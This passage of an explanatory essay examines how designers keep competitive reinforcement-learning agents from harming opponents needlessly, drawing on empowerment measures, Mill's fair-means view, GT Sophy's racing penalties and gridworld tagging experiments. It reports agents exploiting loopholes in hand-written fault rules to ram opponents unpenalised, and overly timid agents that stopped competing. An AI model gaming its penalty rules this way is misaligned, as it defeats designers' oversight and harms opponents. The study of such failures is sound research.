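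These rates apply to layouts in which boxes trapped the user at the start, so they do not estimate how often assistants disempower people elsewhere. The comparison with a random assistant also raises the baseline problem again. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because freeing it did nothing for the user. This counts as disempowerment only because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box. A designer who thinks a competitor has no duty to rescue its opponent would choose a different baseline.

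To remedy this, the researchers had the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this on a separate set of 106 layouts in which an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts and had no significant effect in the rest, but the user's reward fell significantly. The conflict should be sharper for a competitor, because it often gains directly from getting in its opponent's way.

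A sum also allows a large gain for one party to outweigh the complete loss of another's options. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, combine people's power in a way that limits such trades. If person i has Iᵢ bits of power, the total is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξIᵢ),

where a higher ξ gives more weight to people with little power. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each have a total of 1. If one of them drops to 0 bits, the total falls below 0, however much power the other gains. A designer could use this form to keep A from ever reducing B to helplessness, while still letting it take smaller advantages.

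### Options that are worth nothing

Counting options makes sense only if having more of them usually helps. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) derives a lower bound on an agent's average reward across goals from its empowerment, assuming that the goals are spread evenly over all states and that the agent pursues them reasonably well. In *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026), Ji, Levine and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for environments with a finite number of states. Their agent learns a set of skills, then picks the best one for a randomly drawn reward function, and the lower bound on its average return rises with its empowerment. An agent with more empowerment can still earn less than one with less empowerment, however, and Ji and colleagues give an example.

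The guarantee assumes that no state is more likely to matter than any other. Ji and colleagues show that without this assumption, an agent can have arbitrarily high empowerment and still gain almost nothing from it. The assumption fails in foraging because B cares about apples. If A shuts B into an empty corner where it can reach 16 squares, B has 4 bits of empowerment but can't get an apple. If B could reach only two apple trees, it would have just 1 bit, even though it could get apples.

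Heitzig and Potham count attainable goals instead of distinguishable outcomes. For each goal g, they estimate C(g), the discounted probability that the person attains it, and define that person's power as log₂ Σ C(g)², using the exponent they recommend. B has 2 bits of power if it is certain to attain each of four goals, but log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits if it attains each half the time, the same as if it had a single certain goal. A goal can be any set of states, so a designer could treat the whole empty corner as one goal and each apple tree as another. Being able to wander around the corner would then add little to B's power. But the designer would again be deciding what matters to B, which the option-based view was meant to avoid.

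### The broken basket

Suppose the foraging field has four patches of trees. At the start of the next episode, B can walk to any patch and either pick an apple there or leave it, which gives eight outcomes, or 3 bits. With a broken basket, B can still walk to all four patches but can't collect anything, so it has four outcomes, or 2 bits. A penalty on the lost bit therefore deters A from breaking the basket. If breaking it earned A an extra apple, the penalty's weight would have to exceed one apple per bit, and information theory doesn't determine what that weight should be.

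The calculation also depends on what the designer includes in the state. If the state records only B's position, B has four outcomes with or without the basket, so the damage doesn't change the measure. The lookahead must also extend into the next episode, because otherwise it assigns no value to a basket that B would use only after the current contest ends.

The results for A's other options depend on when the designer measures.

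| What A does | B's options during the contest | B's options afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Forages | Fall as apples disappear | Unchanged |
| Tags B, early or late | None while B cannot move | Unchanged |
| Breaks the basket | Fall if B still has apples to collect | Fall from 3 bits to 2 |

If the opponent's ability to act is measured during the contest, tagging counts against A, but so does ordinary foraging. Measuring it afterwards protects the basket and leaves A free to forage, but A can also tag late without penalty, and late tagging is the only one of its acts that fails the Pareto test.

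### The chess objection

In many contests, a player wins by reducing the opponent's options. A chess player has 20 legal first moves, or about 4.3 bits one step ahead. A check may leave the opponent with a single legal reply, or 0 bits, and checkmate leaves none. Guckelsberger and colleagues themselves give a chess program as an example of an adversary that aims to defeat the player without cheating. An agent penalized heavily for every bit its opponent lost would avoid pins, checks and checkmate, and so would play badly.

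The number of legal moves is also a poor guide to how well the opponent is doing. Stalemate leaves a player with no legal moves, just as checkmate does, but the game is a draw. In zugzwang, a player has legal moves but would be better off if it could pass.

A small penalty would do less damage. If A's reward depends mainly on winning and only slightly on its opponent's mobility, A will choose the less restrictive of two equally reliable wins. But nobody thinks a chess player wrongs an opponent by choosing the more restrictive win, so the penalty would correct something that isn't a fault.

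Supporters of the view can reply that a designer should protect only the options a player has outside the contest or after it. A checkmated player can set up the pieces and play again with the same 20 first moves, but a player whose hand was broken by its opponent cannot. B's empowerment at the start of the next contest should therefore be no lower than at the start of this one. This version lets A play chess at full strength but stops it from breaking the basket.

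The reply works best when each contest starts afresh. Guckelsberger and colleagues note that in most games, players gain options and influence as they progress, through better weapons, more units or more resources. If these carry over, an ordinary defeat also leaves the loser with fewer options next time. If B had to eat its apples to stay strong, it would start the next episode weaker after a fair loss, and a firm that loses its customers may not have the money to launch another product. In a market there may be no next contest, because the current one never ends. The designer then has to decide which of B's lasting losses are part of the competition, since this can't be determined by counting B's options.

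## Penalising only what the rules of the contest forbid

A firm can lose its customers to a better product or because a rival burned down its factory. It may be equally unable to compete in both cases, so counting its remaining options would not distinguish them. Most people would object only to the fire, because of how the rival won. On this view, a loss is legitimate if the winner used permitted means, however large the loss is.

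The classic statement of this idea is in chapter 5 of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Someone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination benefits from other people's wasted effort and disappointment. Mill thinks society does better if this doesn't deter people from pursuing their goals, so disappointed competitors have no legal or moral right to be spared the loss. Society should interfere only when the winner used means that are against the general interest, namely "fraud or treachery, and force".

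For a learning agent, this becomes a penalty f for each foul. If A commits n fouls, it maximises u₁ − f·n, so a foul is worthwhile only if it raises u₁ by more than f. In the foraging example, a penalty above one apple stops A from tagging early, and any penalty stops it from tagging late. Foraging carries no penalty, so A can win by as much as its speed allows. Early tagging is treated the same way in the constant-sum variant, because the penalty depends on what A did and not on how the apples were divided. The designer doesn't need to know what B values. A baseline defined as A's best play without tagging would have a similar effect, but that definition already includes the rule against tagging.

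The penalty works only if the designer can specify what counts as a foul. This is easy in a gridworld, where tagging is a separate action. It is harder in motor racing, where the same turn of the wheel can be a fair pass or a dangerous one, depending on where the other car is and what its driver does next.

### What stewards consider

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail how researchers at Sony AI trained a competitive agent to race fairly. They built the agent, GT Sophy, to race against the world's best players of Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic PlayStation driving game.

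Human judges called stewards review incidents during a race and decide who, if anyone, to penalise. The game then forces the offender to slow to 100 km/h in certain parts of the track. Stewards accept small accidental contacts, which are common. The rules are otherwise ambiguous, and stewards consider the context, such as how the contact affects the cars afterwards. They might therefore penalise a light bump that spins a car off in a corner but not an equally light bump on a straight.

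GT Sophy received a signal whenever it touched another car, but no signal for whether a steward would have penalised the contact. Fault in racing also depends on what both drivers do. If a human brakes slightly early for a corner, an agent following closely may hit the car from behind and get the penalty. Wurman and colleagues point out that in zero-sum games such as chess and Go, one player's poor move never earns the other a penalty.

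### The passing bonus and the collision penalties

The team gave GT Sophy a weighted sum of several rewards and tuned the weights by hand. The main reward was for progress along the track, with penalties for leaving the course or hitting a wall. Progress alone did not make the agent try to win, because it could follow a fast opponent and collect reward without risking a collision. The team therefore added a passing bonus:

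Σ (dᵢ − dᵢ′)·wᵢ, summed over every opponent i.

Here dᵢ is the distance along the track to opponent i, positive if the opponent is ahead, and dᵢ′ is the same distance a tenth of a second later. The factor wᵢ is 1 if the opponent is no more than 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind at either moment, and 0 otherwise. If the agent goes from 10 metres behind an opponent to 5 metres ahead, the bonus adds up to 10 − (−5) = 15. An agent that loses ground to an opponent loses reward at the same rate, which encourages it to defend its position.

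When two such agents are within 20 metres of each other, passing is zero-sum, because each metre that earns one a bonus gives the other an equal penalty. A harm weight below 1 on this term would only shrink the bonus, so the team penalised types of collision instead.

| Penalty | Formula | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Any collision | −max cᵢ | The agent touches another car, whoever is at fault |
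| Rear-end | −Σ cᵢ·aᵢ·‖v − vᵢ‖² | The agent touches a car that is ahead of it |
| Unsporting collision | −max uᵢ | The agent rear-ends or sideswipes a car on a straight, or has a collision in a curve that did not come from an opponent rear-ending it |

In these formulas, cᵢ is 1 if the agent is touching opponent i, aᵢ is 1 if that opponent is ahead, and uᵢ is 1 if the collision meets the conditions in the last row. The velocities of the two cars are v and vᵢ. The rear-end penalty grows with the square of the difference in velocity, so a collision at a difference of 10 metres per second is penalised 25 times as heavily as one at 2. This penalty applies even if the car ahead brakes without warning, so it only approximates fault. The team used the unsporting-collision penalty on one track, the Circuit de la Sarthe, where the cars can exceed 300 km/h.

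### From timid driving to loopholes

The team arrived at this combination after simpler designs failed. Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes those earlier attempts.

In the first tests against some of Polyphony's best racers, the agent received a penalty for every collision. It sometimes braked too much around opponents, or gave way when they approached. The penalty was the same whoever caused the collision, so the agent had a reason to avoid anybody who might hit it, even if stewards would have blamed the other driver. To show the effect more clearly, the team trained another agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove alone.

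The team next tried to penalise only the collisions the agent caused. They considered training a classifier to predict which driver was to blame for a collision, but had too few labelled examples. Instead, they wrote the rules by hand, using their limited data and their conversations with stewards. Every version produced an agent that found ways to hit opponents without incurring the penalty.

In an internal test just over a week before GT Sophy's first public event in July 2021, the agents rammed opponents out of the way and blocked them too aggressively. The testers warned that officials would disqualify such agents. In the remaining week, the team switched to a small penalty for any contact plus larger ones for clear faults, then trained and tested new agents.

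### Why more precise blame made the driving worse

Wurman and colleagues report that as they tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive. This is surprising, since a more accurate rule should make the agent behave more as stewards want.

A likely explanation is that a rule's accuracy on ordinary collisions doesn't carry over to the collisions an agent learns to cause. Suppose a rule agrees with stewards on 95 out of 100 typical incidents. Training rewards the agent for finding the kinds of incident where the rule wrongly excuses it, so these soon become more common. For example, a rule that always blamed the car behind would let an agent brake hard in front of a rival without being penalised. A penalty for any contact is wrong about fault more often, but it applies to every collision.

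The size of that penalty still matters. Suppose, for simplicity, that passing a car is worth 3 points, and that sometimes the only way past is a shove that the fault rules miss. If the penalty for any contact is c, shoving earns 3 − c, so the agent will shove when c is below 3. If a clean attempt to pass carries a 10% risk of accidental contact, it earns 3 − 0.1c on average, so the agent will stop trying to pass when c is above 30. When c is between 3 and 30, the agent tries to pass if it can do so cleanly and otherwise stays behind.

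The upper limit equals 3 divided by the risk of accidental contact, so it rises as the agent becomes more skilful. At a risk of 2%, the limit is 150. This fits Sony AI's explanation of why the final agent raced competitively even though it was penalised for every collision, as the first agent had been. Sony AI said that by then the agent drove much better around other cars and had trained against better opponents.

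Part of the improvement came from what the agent could perceive. In an early version, virtual rays measured the distance to nearby cars. The rays left blind spots and did not directly show how fast an opponent was moving. An agent that cannot tell whether the car ahead is slowing down has to keep its distance. The final version listed the nearby cars in order, with their positions, velocities and accelerations. Sony AI examined the final agent's value estimates at a moment when it was driving beside an opponent on a straight. Even with the cars very close together, the agent preferred to drive straight on, and the estimates dropped sharply only for steering into the other car.

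Greater skill was not enough on Sarthe. Raising the penalty for any collision made the agent very timid there, so the team added a penalty for unsporting collisions.

### Results against human drivers

On 2 July 2021, four GT Sophy cars raced against four of the best Gran Turismo drivers on three tracks. First place earned 10 points and last place 1, with double points on Sarthe. The humans won 86–70. The agents received two collision infractions and one warning, while the humans received one infraction.

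GT Sophy won the rematch on 21 October by 104 points to 52. Sarthe had the most incidents, and the agents received two penalties there for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings.

GT Sophy won the rematch clearly but still collected more contact penalties than its human opponents on that track. The numbers are too small to show that it drove less fairly than the humans, but they don't support a claim that it drove more fairly. The improvement since July isn't evidence for the collision penalties in particular, because the team changed the training regime, the network's size, some features and rewards, and the training opponents between the two events.

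A controlled comparison gives better evidence. The researchers trained one version of the October agent without the any-collision penalty and another without any collision penalties. Teams of four raced on Sarthe against copies of the October agent, and the researchers counted "questionable collisions", a rough indication of possible penalties. The agents became notably more aggressive as the researchers removed parts of the penalty. Test drivers and stewards judged both altered versions much too unsportsmanlike, so penalties aimed at clear faults were not enough on their own, even in the final design.

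### The effect of training opponents

Agents trained with the same reward function can behave very differently depending on the opponents they train against. Sony AI trained five agents from scratch against each of three groups of opponents and tested them against the October agent.

| Training opponents | Conduct in the test races |
|---|---|
| The game's built-in drivers only | Middling scores and many collisions |
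| Earlier agents prone to causing accidents | Avoided other cars and were not very competitive |
| A mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved earlier agents | The best scores and the fewest unsporting collisions |

Sony AI suggests that the built-in drivers behaved too much alike for the agents to learn how to handle anyone else. The agents that trained with aggressive opponents developed what Sony AI calls a kind of "learned helplessness". They had learned that being near another car usually led to a collision, so they stayed away from other cars. In the calculation above, if aggressive opponents raise the risk of contact during a clean pass from 10% to 50%, the upper limit on c falls from 30 to 6, and a penalty of 10 that used to allow fair racing now stops the agent from passing.

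Training an agent only against copies of itself did not work either, because the copies never made the small errors that humans make. The team eventually chose the mixture of opponents by hand.

Drone racing shows a similar pattern. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that policies trained to fly alone had an 85% chance of colliding at the first gate in four-player races. Agents from the same training run could race without collisions by coordinating implicitly, but this coordination did not generalise, and the completion rate fell to about 60% in races between identical policies. Training against a varied league of opponents made behaviour more robust.

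The drone study also shows that a contest's scoring affects whether dangerous play is worthwhile. If only first place counts, the fast policies trained alone may be the better choice, because they win more often even though they crash more. Any scoring that rewards consistent finishing favours the league-trained policies. An organiser can therefore discourage reckless racing by changing the scoring, without defining a foul.

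### Rules precise enough to check

Some racing rules are easier to define than blame for a collision. *Fair Play in the Fast Lane* (Huang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) formalises two of them for a race between a defender in front and an attacker behind. The defender counts as blocking when it is ahead and the sideways distance between the cars is no more than a car's width.

The one-motion rule lets the defender move across to block only once. The defender breaks this rule if, at four successive moments, it is not blocking, blocking, not blocking, and blocking again. The enough-space rule forbids the defender from moving into the path of an attacker that is within a car's width of the track's edge and more than 1.5 metres per second faster than the defender.

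Huang and colleagues used a planning program to choose each car's manoeuvres. It gave the defender a score of

1.1 × its own progress − the attacker's progress − 15 if it broke a rule,

with progress in metres. They simulated 50 starting positions on a straight and 50 in a corner, with an attacker that was faster than the defender. They also varied which of the players knew the rules. The results for the straight show the attacker's average lead in metres after six seconds, where a negative number means it was still behind.

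| Who knows the rule | One-motion rule | Enough-space rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | −2.10 | −2.10 |
| Both players | 4.27 | 1.46 |
| Only the attacker | −2.10 | −2.10 |
| Only the defender | −2.10 | −0.52 |

Without the rules, the slower car could keep the faster one behind it. When both players knew the one-motion rule, the attacker waited for the defender to block once, then moved to the other side and passed. With the rule, the defender lost about 6.4 metres relative to the attacker on average. This was well below the penalty of 15 for breaking the rule, so breaking it would have left the defender worse off, and the defender never broke a rule it knew.

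The results support the view that rules can make a contest fairer without making it less competitive. They also show that it may not be enough for only one player to know the rules. An attacker that didn't know the one-motion rule assumed the defender would keep blocking, so it never tried to pass, even though the defender would have obeyed the rule.

However, the set-up was much simpler than GT Sophy's. It had only two cars, each could aim for only two positions across the track, and a separate constraint ruled out collisions. The experiment therefore avoided the question of who is to blame for contact, which had caused Sony AI the most trouble. A planner with so few options also has little chance of finding a loophole.

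### Rules that permit cruelty

A contest's rules may allow conduct that still seems gratuitous. If the foraging game permits tagging, A breaks no rule by tagging B late, even though A gains nothing and two apples rot. Rules can also miss harms their designers did not foresee. If the rules penalise tagging but don't mention baskets, A can break B's basket without penalty, and the penalty for tagging may even make this a more attractive way to weaken B.

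Supporters of the view can distinguish a contest's actual rules from the rules it ought to have. Mill's test is whether permitting a method serves the general interest, and he adds that conflicts between people's interests often arise from "bad social institutions". On this reading, breaking the basket is a use of force, and a rulebook that allows it is a bad one. But Mill's list does not apply directly to every game. Boxers and players of team battle games such as Dota 2 use force by agreement, so the designer still has to decide which kinds of force belong to the contest. If the answer depends on whether a method wastes value or leaves the loser disabled, the designer is again judging harm by its effects.

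### Human judges as a way to fill the gaps

Sports deal with incomplete rules by giving referees discretion. A steward can penalise a manoeuvre that nobody thought to forbid, or excuse a technical foul that affected no one. The GT Sophy team also relied on such judgement, mostly after training. They saved thousands of policies and filtered them by speed, time off the course and collisions. A committee then reviewed the test results and videos and chose a few policies that seemed the most competitive and best behaved. Test drivers raced against the finalists, and their opinions influenced the final choice.

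At the start of the Sarthe race, all eight cars accelerated from a standstill into a tight sequence of corners, and against human drivers the result was always chaotic. The team tried many reward functions before finding a policy whose starts the test drivers accepted and that did not give up too many places. In the October race, GT Sophy used this policy for the first 2,100 metres and then switched to a slightly more competitive one. The agent that started in front still collided with a human driver in those corners and fell to last place, but it recovered to win.

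Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, tested human feedback more systematically. They asked a language model to write reward functions for an agent that should win races, obey standard racing rules and show good sportsmanship. Their system worked in four rounds:

1. The language model wrote ten reward functions as computer code.
2. A filter kept the five that best matched earlier judgements, and the system trained an agent with each.
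3. A second model compared the agents in pairs, using video and driving data, and picked the best.
4. One of the researchers watched that agent and wrote comments for the next round.

An agent passed the conduct test if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the course than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. All ten runs of the system with human comments produced an agent that passed, compared with only three of ten when a language model wrote the comments. Three of the ten agents trained with human comments also finished higher on average than GT Sophy.

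The large gap between the two versions suggests that human comments did much to keep the agents' driving clean. But the test counted all time in contact, regardless of fault, so it could not show whether the remaining collisions were fair. An agent that avoided other cars altogether would pass the test but have trouble winning.

People also disagree about what good racing looks like. Ma and colleagues asked ten people who knew the game to compare pairs of agents under the same instruction. These judges agreed with one another 78.54% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had guessed. The model's comparisons matched the human judges' 74.14% of the time, so it could replace some of their work. The comparisons covered speed as well as sportsmanship, so agreement about fouls alone could be higher or lower.

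If judgements are easy enough to collect, a designer can use them to tune a reward function directly. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) does this for Gran Turismo 7, learning the weights of reward features from preferences instead of setting them by hand. The resulting agent may still exploit mistakes in the learned weights, as GT Sophy exploited the handwritten fault rules, so people still need to check its behaviour after each round of training.

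Sony has continued to develop GT Sophy as a commercial product. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) calls sportsmanship the hardest problem of the project. Researcher Alisa Devlic says the team had neither precisely defined rules nor a dataset to learn from. Version 2.1, released in March 2025, was trained for greater sportsmanship, and Polyphony described the behaviour of version 3.0, from December 2025, as its most authentic yet. The account gives no collision or penalty figures for either version, so these are the companies' own assessments.

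Clean driving remains difficult for a research version that drives from camera images. In *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025), the researchers chose a version of the agent that spent less time in contact with other cars than the worst human result they had seen. In at least one test, this agent still had more contact than both the human champion and GT Sophy, which could use precise information about other cars to avoid collisions at the first corner.

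Human judges work best where a sport already has experienced referees and shared expectations. A new gridworld game or an automated market may have neither, so its judges would have to develop standards as they went along. Judges also can't penalise harms they don't notice. If they watch one foraging episode at a time, they may see B fail to collect apples without knowing that A broke its basket in the previous episode.

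## Whether harming opponents pays in gridworld games

How much these penalties must change agents' behavior depends on why trained agents harm opponents. In the foraging example, an early tag earns A an apple and a late tag earns it nothing. If trained agents tag only for gain, late tagging should be rare, and the designer can concentrate on cases like the early tag, where A gives something up by sparing B. If agents also tag for nothing, the designer has a problem even if he or she accepts every tag that brings a gain. Experiments with gridworld games offer some evidence, because many of these games let one player disable another without rewarding it for doing so.

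### One action with several uses

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced a two-player game called Gathering. Each apple is worth one point and grows back after a fixed time. A player can fire a beam in the direction it faces, and two hits "tag" the other player, removing it from the game for a set number of steps. A tag gives neither player any reward, so the only reason to tag is to get more apples.

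Players can also tag each other in Harvest and Cleanup, and neither game rewards the tag itself. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) notes that a player in Cleanup can't clean the river and pick apples at the same time, so each would rather leave the cleaning to others.

The same beam can serve quite different purposes in these games:

- A player that removes a rival can pick the rival's share of the apples.
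- A player can defend a patch by tagging intruders. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) describes a closed version of Harvest with rooms full of apples, where it takes two agents to protect a room. If the intruder would have stripped the patch, tagging it can leave the whole group with more apples.
- In Cleanup, a player can tag someone who picks apples but never cleans. This pays only if the target cleans more afterwards, so it is pointless against an opponent with a fixed policy.

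A count of tags is therefore a poor measure of how much gratuitous harm took place. The damage from a hit also varies between games and versions. In the versions used in *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), a hit sends the target to a random starting point, so the target may lose only the time it takes to walk back. In a version of Cleanup for language models, used in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), a hit freezes the target for five steps. In Territory, a second hit eliminates the target.

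### Scarcity and the length of a tag

Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a tag removed its target. A simplified calculation shows why both should matter. Suppose the field supplies one apple every five steps, and each player can pick at most that many. Two players who share the field equally get 0.1 apples per step each. If A removes B for 25 steps, A gets 0.2 per step and so picks 2.5 extra apples. A forgoes half an apple during the five steps it spends aiming and firing, so it gains 2 apples overall. If the field supplies twice as many apples, both players already pick as fast as they can. A then gains nothing by removing B, and it forgoes one apple while aiming and firing.

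The researchers trained two independent deep Q-networks for 40 million steps in each setting. They measured aggression by how often an agent fired its beam while both players were in the game. Agents fired often when apples were scarce and tags lasted long, and less often when apples were plentiful or tags were brief. These differences appeared early in training. When beam use changed later, it almost always rose.

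The effects of changing the agents also fit the idea that aggression follows reward. Agents that gave more weight to future reward were more aggressive, which makes sense because the extra apples arrive only after the tag. When apples were very abundant, even these agents did not learn to attack. Larger networks produced more aggression, and Leibo and colleagues suggest that this is because hitting a moving opponent is harder to learn than picking apples. If so, an agent that doesn't attack may just not have learned to aim.

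The researchers also matched aggressive policies against peaceful ones and recorded their rewards. When the payoffs formed a social dilemma, it was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two aggressive players took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful player facing an aggressive one had none. An agent can therefore have a defensive reason to tag, even if it would do well in a peaceful game.

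The measure is crude because it counts every shot, including those that hit nobody. The agents also kept choosing a random action 10% of the time. With eight possible actions, that alone would fire the beam about 12 times in a 1,000-step episode. The experiment shows that agents are more aggressive when tagging increases their reward. It can't show whether they still fire when tagging doesn't increase their reward because of exploration, habit or something else.

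### Attacking in a survival game

In *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, Fanti (2023) changed the incentives more directly. The agents act in a simulated room with realistic physics instead of a grid. They carry a short-range weapon, collect items that restore health, and take damage outside a circular safe zone that eventually shrinks to nothing. Fanti trained agents in eight variants, four with two agents and four with two teams of two. Some variants had boxes that agents could break.

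| Variant | Reward | Episode ends when | Conduct towards opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, 1 | +1 per step alive | All are dead | Did not seek each other out, but almost always attacked in range |
| Two agents, 2 | +1 per step alive, −1 per step dead | One is left | Almost stopped attacking when the opponent was in range |
| Two agents, 3 (boxes) | Same as 2 | One is left | Attacked boxes but not the opponent |
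| Two agents, 4 (boxes) | Same as 2, plus 100 for a kill and −100 for dying | One is left | Some early kills, some episodes without contact |
| Teams, 1 (boxes) | +1 per step alive | All are dead | Almost always attacked in range |
| Teams, 2, and 3 (boxes) | +1 per step alive, −1 per step dead | One team is left | Almost always attacked in range |
| Teams, 4 (boxes) | Same as 2 and 3, plus 100 for a kill and −100 for dying | One team is left | Attacked opponents and boxes in range |

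Fanti calls the agents in the second and third variants "pacifist", but they had a selfish reason to spare each other. The episode ended as soon as one agent died, so a killer lost all the reward it would have earned by staying alive. Fanti notes that the two agents' returns differed by only one point. Their interests were almost identical, even though the study classes these variants as moderately competitive.

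The first two-agent variant is more informative about unneeded harm. Killing earned no reward and didn't end the episode, yet agents almost always attacked when they had the chance. They may have attacked because a kill still helped indirectly. It removed an opponent that might attack, left more healing items for the survivor, and made the victim drop whatever it was carrying.

The agents might also have been indifferent to attacking. Attacking was a separate yes-or-no choice that an agent could make while moving, so it took no extra time. An agent choosing at random would attack on half of all steps, and if an opponent stayed in range for three steps, the agent would attack at least once 87.5% of the time. Kills rose early in training, perhaps because agents learned to attack, but the agents were also learning to stay alive longer, which gave them more chances to meet.

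In the second variant, agents attacked constantly when nobody was near and almost stopped when an opponent came into range. They could therefore tell harmless attacks from harmful ones, and learned to avoid the harmful ones when they reduced reward. In the first variant, harmful attacks did not reduce reward, so agents had no such reason to avoid them.

The team results fit this explanation too. Killing one of two opponents doesn't end the episode, so the attackers lose much less by making the first kill than they would in a duel. Fanti adds that sharing reward within a team made agents more tolerant of losing a teammate.

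A reward of 100 for killing didn't reliably make agents fight either. At the study's discount factor of 0.99, surviving forever would be worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points, so a certain kill is worth at least as much as any amount of survival. But an agent with even odds in a fight is as likely to lose 100 points as to gain them, so its expected gain from fighting is zero and it does better by staying alive.

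These results are tentative because Fanti trained each variant for only 10 million steps and relied mainly on watching the agents play to judge whether they avoided attacking. In several variants, the agents still had trouble staying inside the safe zone.

### Punishment and standing

Harming an opponent can also benefit an agent by influencing other agents. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, point out that when agents compete to be chosen as partners, one may punish a cooperative peer to lower that peer's standing and look better by comparison. Suppose a third forager chose its next partner by the number of apples each player had collected. Late tagging would cut B's total from four to two and might win A the partnership, so a tag that gained A nothing in one episode could help it in the next.

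Dasgupta and Musolesi take this point from a study of people and don't test it in their own simulation. In their model, an agent's reputation depends on what it does and doesn't fall when the agent is punished.

The simulation does show how the use of punishment depends on how it changes the punisher's score. Five agents played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and then chose whether to punish. Punishing took 10 points from the punisher and 3 from the target, but an agent that punished a defector got points back. When it got back 7, for a net loss of 3, the agents did not learn to punish. When it got back 12, for a net gain of 2, they learned to punish defectors, and cooperation spread.

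An agent that punished a cooperator always lost the full 10 points, while the cooperator lost 3. Agents that could punish only their own partners often did this at first, but eventually punished only defectors. Agents that judged other pairs never completely stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that cooperation spread so quickly in those groups that the agents saw too few defectors to learn whom to punish. Both kinds of agent also kept exploring at a rate of 0.2, which would produce a random punishment at one opportunity in ten. Exploration can't explain the difference between them, because the rate was the same. Incomplete learning is a simpler explanation than spite, although an observer who saw only the final behaviour might infer spite because the agents gave up more points than they took.

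In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) instead deliberately build hostility into the agent. Their agent learns a cooperative policy and a defecting policy at once. Like Empathic DQN, it estimates the other player's prospects by applying its own value function from the other's position. The cooperative policy adds a multiple of this estimate to the agent's own value, and the defecting policy subtracts a multiple of it, which amounts to a negative harm weight. The agent switches between the two policies depending on how its partner behaves.

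A single agent of this kind could lead partners to cooperate when they would otherwise have learned to defect. Its hostile policy can therefore benefit both players, even though the agent places a negative value on the partner's success at each step. The designer chooses how heavily to weight the partner's loss, and the formula doesn't limit that loss to what is needed to change the partner's behaviour.

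### What newer experiments change

The early results may depend on the learning algorithm as well as the game. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) trained agents in Harvest with a reward of one point per apple. With deep Q-networks, they reproduced an earlier finding that agents first strip the field and later learn to avoid this. With the same reward but PPO, a newer method that adjusts the policy directly, agents kept over-harvesting even after prolonged training.

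Caftory and colleagues also tried to reduce conflict. They scored whole episodes, trained a network to predict which of two episodes would score higher, and used its predictions as each agent's reward. One of their scores was "peace", the share of time that agents spend untagged. If five agents play for 1,000 steps and each is tagged out for 100 of them, peace is 0.9. When they rewarded peace together with the total harvest, peace improved and the harvest did not fall.

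This suggests that the groups could have harvested as much with less tagging. Individual taggers may still have gained, since a tag can move apples from one player to another without changing the total. The peace score also counts a tag that protects a patch the same as one that serves no purpose.

*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* trains agents on group objectives, which removes most of their private motive to shoot each other. Some of its methods maximise total reward, and others also favour equal shares. In Harvest, shots fell close to zero under all but two methods. In Cleanup, they fell but levelled off at 50 to 100 per 500-step episode, compared with about 200 cleaning actions.

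The agents in Cleanup had no selfish reason to take apples from one another, so rivalry probably doesn't explain the remaining shots. But the count doesn't separate hits from misses, and sending a player to another part of the map may sometimes help the group. A policy that still chooses some actions at random would also fire occasionally.

These newer studies do not contradict the link that Leibo and colleagues found between aggression and scarcity, but they do not repeat that experiment either. Levels of aggression also cannot be compared directly across the studies, because Leibo and colleagues counted shots per step, Caftory and colleagues measured time out of the game, and the study of group objectives counted shots per episode.

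### A test for unneeded harm

A proper test has to ensure that harming an opponent neither raises nor lowers the agent's own return. Making apples abundant in Gathering doesn't achieve this, because firing uses a step that the agent could spend picking apples. An agent that maximizes only its own return would stop firing for that reason alone.

A modified version of Gathering could avoid this problem:

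1. Give A and B separate fields, so that removing B never earns A an apple.
2. Keep B's policy fixed, don't let B shoot back, and make sure that nothing A does affects later episodes.
3. Give A two beams that each take one step. One removes B, and the other hits a dummy.
4. Offer the choice only when A has no apples to pick or walk towards, so that firing either beam has the same return as standing still.
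5. Train until A's return and its use of both beams stop changing, then turn off exploration and measure how often it uses each.

The designer needs the harmless beam because an indifferent agent may still harm B by chance. If agents choose the harmful beam about as often as the harmless one, they are indifferent to the harm. B still suffers, but the rule of strict necessity would correct this without making A worse off. If agents consistently prefer the harmful beam, something other than indifference must explain the preference.

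A designer should judge this preference over many separately trained agents. Even thousands of shots from a single agent can't replace the extra training runs, because that agent might always use the harmful beam only because it happened to settle on it early. If each agent settled on one of the two beams with equal chance, all of five agents would choose the harmful beam about 3% of the time, and at least 15 of 20 would do so about 2% of the time.

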